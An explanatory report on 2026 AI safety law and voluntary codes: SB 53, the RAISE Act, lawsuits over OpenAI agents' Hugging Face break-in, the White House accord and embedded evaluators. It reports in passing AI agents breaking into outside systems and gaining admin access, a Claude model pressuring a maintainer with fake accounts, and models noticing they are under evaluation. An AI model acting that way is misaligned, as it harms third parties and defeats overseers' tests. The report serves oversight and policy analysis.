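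California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU can fine a company of that size about 600 times as much. Even if every breach were detected, a fine as small as California's would not deter a company that expected to gain many millions by releasing a model early. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may deter it more.

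Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they addressed opponents' concerns by dropping mandatory independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

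### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and now defines "large" by revenue instead of computing power.

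| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
| Compulsory independent audits | No | No |

New York's new office may be the most important difference. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that it can write regulations, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers will help pay for oversight. A specialist regulator with its own income could learn what good frameworks contain and might eventually require developers to improve weak ones, if its powers allow. California gave up some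 of this flexibility when lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the state's act covers.

New York's act gives whistleblowers weaker protection. An engineer who knows that a company has ignored its framework must rely on whatever protection other employment laws provide. MultiState also reports that the final act has lower fines than the original proposal.

### Alleged breaches

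The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its *Preparedness Framework* required these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

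Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Under SB 53, a court may have to decide what the framework required when OpenAI released the model, and a clarification published the same day is weak evidence of what the framework meant before. The clarification might have settled the matter if the framework were purely voluntary.

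A later accusation depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), it published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

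OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and pointed to its assessments under the *Preparedness Framework*, which had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks but a poor one for loss of control, because the older framework has no category for it. OpenAI did test whether Astra would attack tempting targets without permission, so the complaint is about a missing rating rather than a complete lack of testing. The complaint is still serious because SB 53 requires a company to publish the results of assessments made under its legal framework. Only the attorney general can enforce that part of the act, so the Midas Project cannot collect the penalty itself.

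The reporting rules did not cover the most serious known accident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the break-in did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not a model that seized control of its own developer's systems, although OpenAI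 also asked for stronger protections against that.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on a California computer crime law that prohibits knowingly entering a computer system, or causing someone to enter it, without permission. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

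LASST also relies on a law that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the law bars a company that develops or uses AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that the injured party was Hugging Face and not LASST.

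California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He says that in one case agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords.

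*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two claims, neither of which depends on SB 53. One is public nuisance, based on the danger that Bonta says OpenAI's testing created for the public. The other, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing. The state wants $2,500 for each violation, the surrender of profits, and a court order to stop the harm. If a court treated each misled user as a separate violation, the penalties for 400 users would match the $1 million maximum for one breach of SB 53.

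To win on nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, regardless of what the company had promised. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. To prove deception, the state has to compare what OpenAI told people with what it did. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. That may be a fair criticism of the state's choice of defendant, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

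### When a broken promise is deception

The federal law that holds companies to their promises is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's test, a company's statement, omission or conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

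Privacy cases show how a broken promise can lead to a large penalty. The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about how it handled their data, and settled the case in 2012 with an order governing the company's future conduct. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order. The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first deceptive promise, so the company faces a greater threat of a fine if it violates the order that follows.

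The test is easy to apply to some AI promises. If a company falsely advertised that outside experts had tested a model, the claim would be easy to disprove. A promise to give a danger "significant attention", as in the White House commitments of 2023, is much harder to enforce because nobody can say exactly when the company has broken it. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, is in a stronger legal position than one that keeps advertising a promise it no longer follows.

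Companies may also argue that safety promises do not affect consumers' choices. The FTC presumes that a specific, explicit claim matters to buyers, but a company could try to show that people who pay for help with email do not base their choice of model on its biological weapons tests. SB 53 avoids this problem by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they affect a sale. However, a company can escape liability under SB 53 if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which is no defence under Section 5.

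The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence, on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages and covered security incidents and safeguards, according to a person familiar with the inquiry. The FTC also wanted marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, which would let it compare the companies' public claims with their conduct. The same person said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify about their products. The demands do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

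States have their own deception laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence and collected children's data. Deception law fits this case because the people allegedly hurt had heard the assurances. It may fit a biological attack less well, because most victims might never have used the model or read its maker's promises.

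### Whether companies respond by promising less

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to make its promises vague or remove them. OpenAI's two frameworks are some evidence of this. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document for "specific regulatory obligations" and its *Preparedness Framework* as the one for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A company with two documents can argue that only the more modest one is binding.

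But OpenAI's legal framework also makes promises about loss of control and harmful manipulation that the older one lacks. The four dangers it covers match the four that signatories of the EU code must assess. The Midas Project could point out the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them. Legal duties seem to have widened the range of dangers OpenAI promised to assess, even if they also encouraged it to keep other promises in a separate document.

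Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is not clear support for the objection. It came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic's stated reasons were competition, inconclusive tests and a lack of government action. Both companies had also begun relaxing their policies in the spring of 2025, before California passed the law. With so few companies and so many other pressures on them, nobody can yet separate the law's effect from the effects of those pressures.

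SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company must publish each material change with a justification, and it cannot drop any of the ten subjects. But it can still adopt a weaker rule if it does so publicly, and the act does not require the justification to be good.

### A law without a minimum standard

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project argues that companies write the standards they are judged by, and that those standards are largely inadequate. SB 53 puts a more careful company at greater legal risk. A company that promises to test its models every month breaks the law if it misses a month, while a rival that promises one test a year and carries it out does not.

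The best defence of this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their safety practices, and public bodies then check their claims. A fixed list of tests might have been out of date within a year. Because companies must publish their frameworks, lawmakers can also compare them and later make the best practices compulsory.

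That defence depends on the state being able to check what companies tell it, which has so far been the weaker part of the arrangement. Lawmakers removed the independent audits, and the worst known accident of the year did not have to be reported. Bonta says OpenAI responded to his investigative subpoena with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

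Lawmakers could also set a few minimum requirements and leave the rest to companies. The EU code already requires signatories to assess four named risks and, with limited exceptions, to use outside evaluators. Under similar rules in California, companies could still choose which tests to run, but they could no longer satisfy the law with a framework that committed them to almost nothing.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

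Congress could replace all of these state rules, but attempts to do so have met strong resistance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to limit state regulation of AI and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month. In November 2026 SB 53 was still in force, and Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still working through many of the same questions.

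California and New York have both left room for a federal system of incident reporting. California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's if it is at least as strict, and New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. This would maintain the standard while sparing companies from filing several versions of the same report. A federal law that overrode SB 53 without replacing it would remove the duty to follow a published framework. States might still be able to sue companies for deception under their general consumer laws, depending on how Congress worded the federal law.

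## The 2026 White House accord and the outside evaluators it calls for

In 2026 the Trump administration had no federal statute on frontier models to enforce, so it made arrangements with the companies that build them. It described most of these arrangements as voluntary.

### The June order and the models Anthropic had to withdraw

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes the administration's executive actions from this period as voluntary, focused on security and intended to promote the use of AI.

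Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are legally binding and carry heavy penalties, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got the models back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result licensing in practice. A company can still release a model without showing it to officials first. But it now knows that officials may take the model off the market afterwards, and that it would lose sales and customers every week the model was offline. A cautious company will therefore ask for approval that no statute requires. In December, VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which supports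 this view.

The government's process is worse than licensing in one respect. Licensing normally comes with an application, published requirements and a way to appeal. An aircraft maker knows what it has to demonstrate to the Federal Aviation Administration, but an AI company risks refusal without public rules on what would satisfy the government. The secrecy also makes the decisions harder to trust. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman", and without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule out that politics influenced the decision to withdraw Anthropic's models.

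On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups praised the administration's efforts on AI but objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to models. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

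### What six companies signed in September

On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, and he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" in the title just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

Chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amodei of Anthropic signed for their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, signed for xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so some later accounts list SpaceX as the signatory.

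Several of these companies had disclosed accidents over the summer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

Zuckerberg reportedly came up with the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had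 helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

Meta's chief executive drafted the accord, which fills one page, plus a page of signatures, and leaves nearly all the detail to each company. A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, complaining that it went beyond the law.

| What each company must have | What it is for | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
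| Internal controls | Monitoring models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; preventing models from hacking other systems | What result should stop training or release |
| An internal team | Making sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a release |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Who counts as independent, what they may see and who reads their report |
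| An independent committee of the board | Overseeing the work, receiving reports from everyone above and making sure the company fixes any problems | What happens if the company's leaders disagree with the committee |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and share good practice. There are no penalties for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

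Trump and the executives wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and that the companies would take the steps whether or not a law required them. The possibility of a future law is a weaker backstop than the one behind the American code on mobile phone bills, where a regulator had already drafted a rule and could revive it.

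Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign the accord, which therefore places no duties on these two large developers. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the EU code, so the missing signatures are poor evidence that they oppose outside checks in general.

### How the accord compares with earlier codes

The accord's main improvement on the 2023 commitments is that someone has to check whether a company's safety measures work.

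The accord also covers models during training, so a signatory would find it harder to argue that an accident like the Hugging Face break-in was not covered by the rules than it would under Californian or European law.

In other ways the companies promised less than before. None of the four steps requires them to publish their findings, whereas the 2023 commitments included public reports on each major model. The accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risk is too high. A company could find a serious danger, report it to its board committee and release the model if the committee considered the problem fixed.

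The four steps closely resemble how large companies check their accounts. Managers run financial controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside accounting firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them. But in accounting, the law supplies much of what the accord lacks. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the directors' committee responsible for choosing and paying the outside auditor. The act also created a body to inspect audit firms. Auditors work to shared standards, so a company cannot decide for itself what counts as profit. AI companies have adopted the structure of financial auditing, but no one has yet written the standards for evaluating AI.

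Board oversight may also constrain management less at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who opposed him. A committee at a company without a controlling shareholder has a better chance of overruling management.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, already had an internal safety group and a board committee to oversee it, so the accord may change little there. It is likely to matter more at Nvidia or xAI if they had weaker arrangements.

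OpenAI's case also shows that having an internal team is not enough. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The signatories promised to "empower" their internal teams, but a team has real power only if it can take a warning to the board or delay a release when executives disagree.

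### The December deadlines

Trump said at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the resulting task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

By then it had already taken its first "action". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that an Anthropic incident had prompted the action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes the action, dated 9 October, as a compulsory duty for all AI companies to report security incidents and fix their causes. AiSeek is a news aggregator, so its account needs some caution. If the account is right, the government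 began adding compulsory rules only ten days after companies had signed a voluntary accord. But the administration had not specified any penalties, and a rule for a whole industry would normally need a statutory basis.

The September accord had no timetable. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published dates that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

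| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors to review whether it is complying | January 2027 |

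These dates make the accord much easier to check. By the start of January, a journalist will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and where to find its roadmap. The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face a lawsuit for deception.

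The dates are much less informative about the quality of the work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire one in December and receive its first report after releasing several more models. Companies also promise only to "aim" for a board meeting.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. That could be useful if auditors push for stronger standards. But an auditor that helps write a company's standards will later be judging its own advice, which is why financial auditors face limits on consulting for the companies they audit.

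Each company also sets its own minimum standards. A company could therefore pass its audit by testing every model exactly as its standards require, even if the tests are too easy to detect a serious danger. Someone who reads only that the company passed would not know that the tests were too easy. To catch this problem, auditors would need permission to judge the standards as well as whether the company follows them.

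### Supporters and critics of the accord

Supporters see the accord as a first agreement among rivals who disagree about nearly everything else. Speaking to reporters, Zuckerberg called it "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, used the same words. He also told the White House meeting that "we can win safely" if the companies worked with the president, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

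Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate. He said companies also need this freedom to invent better safety methods.

The supporters' best argument is speed. The companies signed a text about a week after a dinner conversation, and made dated promises about ten weeks after it. The EU, after passing a law, spent more than nine months drafting its code and then had to wait another year before it could punish anyone. But the companies could move this quickly because they left out the questions that took the EU longest, such as which risks everyone must assess.

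Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, focuses on those omissions in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). He argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines do not resolve this objection, because the companies will write the standards that their auditors check.

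Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing". He cited the hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

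Amodei's comments suggest that he accepts part of the criticism. He said after the lunch that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Trump promised the same day that he would never "stifle" the technology. Both men signed the accord but had different ideas of what should follow it, and its line about future laws is vague enough to suit both.

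### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories have since described arrangements that show what an outside assessment could involve. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

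Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished or nearly finished model for a limited time. They could report what the model did in their tests but had little chance to learn how the company made decisions. Someone who works inside the company can ask why it dropped a test, whether engineers raised concerns, and whether staff follow the published safety framework day to day. Wang and colleagues could not answer questions like these when they scored companies on the 2023 commitments, because they had only public documents.

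Anthropic gives METR broad access, so METR's staff should be able to follow up an unexpected problem. OpenAI instead agrees a scope with each of four organisations. A clear scope helps a specialist to prepare, and four organisations with different skills may notice more than one would. But OpenAI has a say in which questions they ask, and a serious problem could lie outside all four agreements.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over what their evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some of this control is reasonable, since a report could reveal a security weakness or help someone misuse a model. But most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI could remove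 a lot if it uses the term broadly. A long delay could also keep the public from reading about a problem until after the model is on sale.

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. METR's terms therefore indicate what Anthropic will accept from one trusted organisation, but they are not yet its normal practice.

The accord leaves open who should pay for outside assessments. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. METR, a nonprofit, has relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not all of them, because METR still needs companies to grant it access. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic,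 a direct competitor of OpenAI.

A common fund could reduce these conflicts if developers paid into it and someone else assigned the evaluators. New York already plans to charge large developers for part of the cost of its new AI office, so making the industry pay for oversight it does not control is plausible.

There may also be too few qualified evaluators. All six signatories need an auditor by the end of December, and METR already works inside two of them. Unlike the EU code, the accord makes no exception for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company in a hurry might therefore hire an auditing firm that understands corporate controls but knows little about testing frontier models.

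Because METR is present at both companies, its staff may be able to compare the companies' precautions. This could be unexpectedly useful, since Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend partly on how safe its competitors are. METR's staff could not pass one company's secrets to the other, but they could publish an overall judgement of whether both meet a similar standard.

### How similar evaluators are to bank examiners

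Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside the largest American banks. The comparison fits how they work, since examiners who stay for months get to know the staff and can see a problem developing between formal inspections. It fits less well when a company refuses to cooperate.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
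|---|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | Anthropic invited them | OpenAI invited them | The law gives them the right |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | What the agreed scope covers | All of the bank's affairs |
| What the company can do to their reports | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays | Nothing, though it can appeal against findings |
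| What they can publish | Their own findings | Their own findings | Very little about an examination |
| What can follow a bad finding | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Orders, fines and the removal of executives |

A bank cannot turn its examiners away. The examiners can question the bank's officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. If Anthropic refused to show METR an important document, METR could complain publicly or leave. OpenAI's assessors could do the same if OpenAI refused them one, but they cannot delay a release.

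Legal protection is another difference. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities. METR's staff work at Anthropic but are not its employees, so they may not qualify.

One advantage evaluators such as METR have over bank examiners is that they can tell the public what they found. Bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential by law to prevent a panic among depositors, so customers learn little unless the regulator takes formal action. Publicity is the only penalty METR can impose, but a company preparing to sell shares or win government contracts has good reason to fear a critical report.

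Powers are also of little use if officials do not exercise them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An AI company could give evaluators every document they wanted and still fail in the same way if nobody with authority acted on their warnings. Under the accord, the board committee is responsible for acting on them, so its independence matters a great deal.

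### An outside assessment and its effects

A published assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, shows what outside evaluators can and cannot do. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found that no harm had resulted.

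It then investigated the causes and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. To test whether the model had attacked because it thought everything was part of an exercise, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful, but recognising the harm did not reliably stop it from attacking.

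In direct response to the incident, Anthropic published its own assessment the same month, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Other developers then had two detailed accounts of a failure they might find in their own models. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. This is encouraging, but the investigation may not have caused the improvement, since Anthropic had been training new models anyway.

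The newer models' outputs also more often included statements that the model was being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. In December the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

This is a strong argument for putting evaluators inside companies. Evaluators with broad inside access could examine how a model behaves when employees use it for ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test for it to detect. An auditor who sees only the results of a company's planned tests would miss that evidence. The accord would allow a company to hire either kind of evaluator.

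## The arguments for voluntary codes and for binding law

The codes and laws for AI differ most in who checks the results and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

| | Who wrote the rules | Who evaluates | Who checks | Penalty | Who is outside | How quickly the rules can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ethics rules | Conference organisers | Authors | Reviewers and ethics specialists | Rejection of the paper | Anyone who publishes elsewhere | From one conference to the next |
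| White House commitments, 2023 | The government and the companies | The company and testers it invites | Nobody | None | Developers that did not sign | The second group got new wording within two months |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company | The company | Mostly the company | None, unless a law applies | Companies without a framework | Whenever the company chooses |
| G7 code, 2023 | The G7 governments | The developer | OECD staff, for completeness only | None | Developers that ignore it | When the governments agree |
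| EU AI Act and its code | EU lawmakers; independent experts for the code | The company, usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of sales; removal from the market | Companies that stay out of the EU | The Act needs new legislation; the code took over nine months |
| California's SB 53 | Lawmakers; each company writes its framework | The company | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Smaller developers, for the main duties | The act needs new legislation; frameworks can change at any time |
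| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Lawmakers; each company writes its framework | The company | A new state office and the attorney general | Fines | Smaller developers | The office can write regulations |
| White House accord, 2026 | Company executives, with officials | The company | An auditor it appoints and a board committee | None | Amazon, Microsoft and foreign developers | Executives agreed the text in about a week |

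The rules for companies that change fastest carry no penalties, while the slowest to change carry the largest. Supporters of voluntary codes and supporters of binding law disagree about whether slow change or the lack of penalties is the worse problem.

### The case for codes

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary code is that it can be adopted faster than a law. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei wanted lawmakers to hurry, but some lawmakers have instead asked the laboratories to act. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. The letter asked for this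 because AI would probably advance faster than government could respond, but it did not present the agreement as a replacement for legislation.

Companies can agree quickly if they leave out the hard questions, as the signatories of the White House accord did. Governments can also move fast, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after Trump's June order. But the department had no published criteria for doing so. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reports that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. A law that lets an agency update the details, as New York's does, is a slower but more predictable way to keep up.

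Companies also know more about their models than officials do. Anthropic (2026) called frontier AI evaluation a "young" discipline in its June policy framework, and was more confident about some of its proposals than others. Lawfare warns that the definitions in current bills may not fit future models.

Companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them design the tests, but a poor reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know best how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but has no special authority to decide what chance of an epidemic other people should accept.

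Codes can apply across borders more easily than laws, since a company can follow one policy everywhere it works. A national regulator can bind a foreign provider only if the provider sells or operates in its territory, as *Beyond Training* points out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* sees this uniformity as a weakness, because the company's policy applies regardless of what people in each country would prefer. A code also binds only those who accept it, while American companies that would rather not follow the EU's law have had to, because they want European customers.

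A code can also serve as a trial before a rule becomes law. In June, Amodei described Anthropic as moving through such stages, first supporting laws in California, New York and Illinois that required openness, and now wanting "more serious and binding regulation" modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. But a trial is informative only if someone measures the results, which the White House did not do for its 2023 commitments. Laws can also serve as trials, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes American states as laboratories testing different approaches to legislation.

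In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a different argument for voluntary action, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

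The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and care about, and worst for expensive precautions that few outsiders understand. Amodei accepts that competition also pushes standards down. He also admits that a company influences its rivals more when it leads them, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

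The last argument for codes is that law entrenches large companies, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever the firm's size. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year takes up 0.025% of a company's annual sales if they are $20 billion, and 10% if they are $50 million. Sacks raised this objection in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

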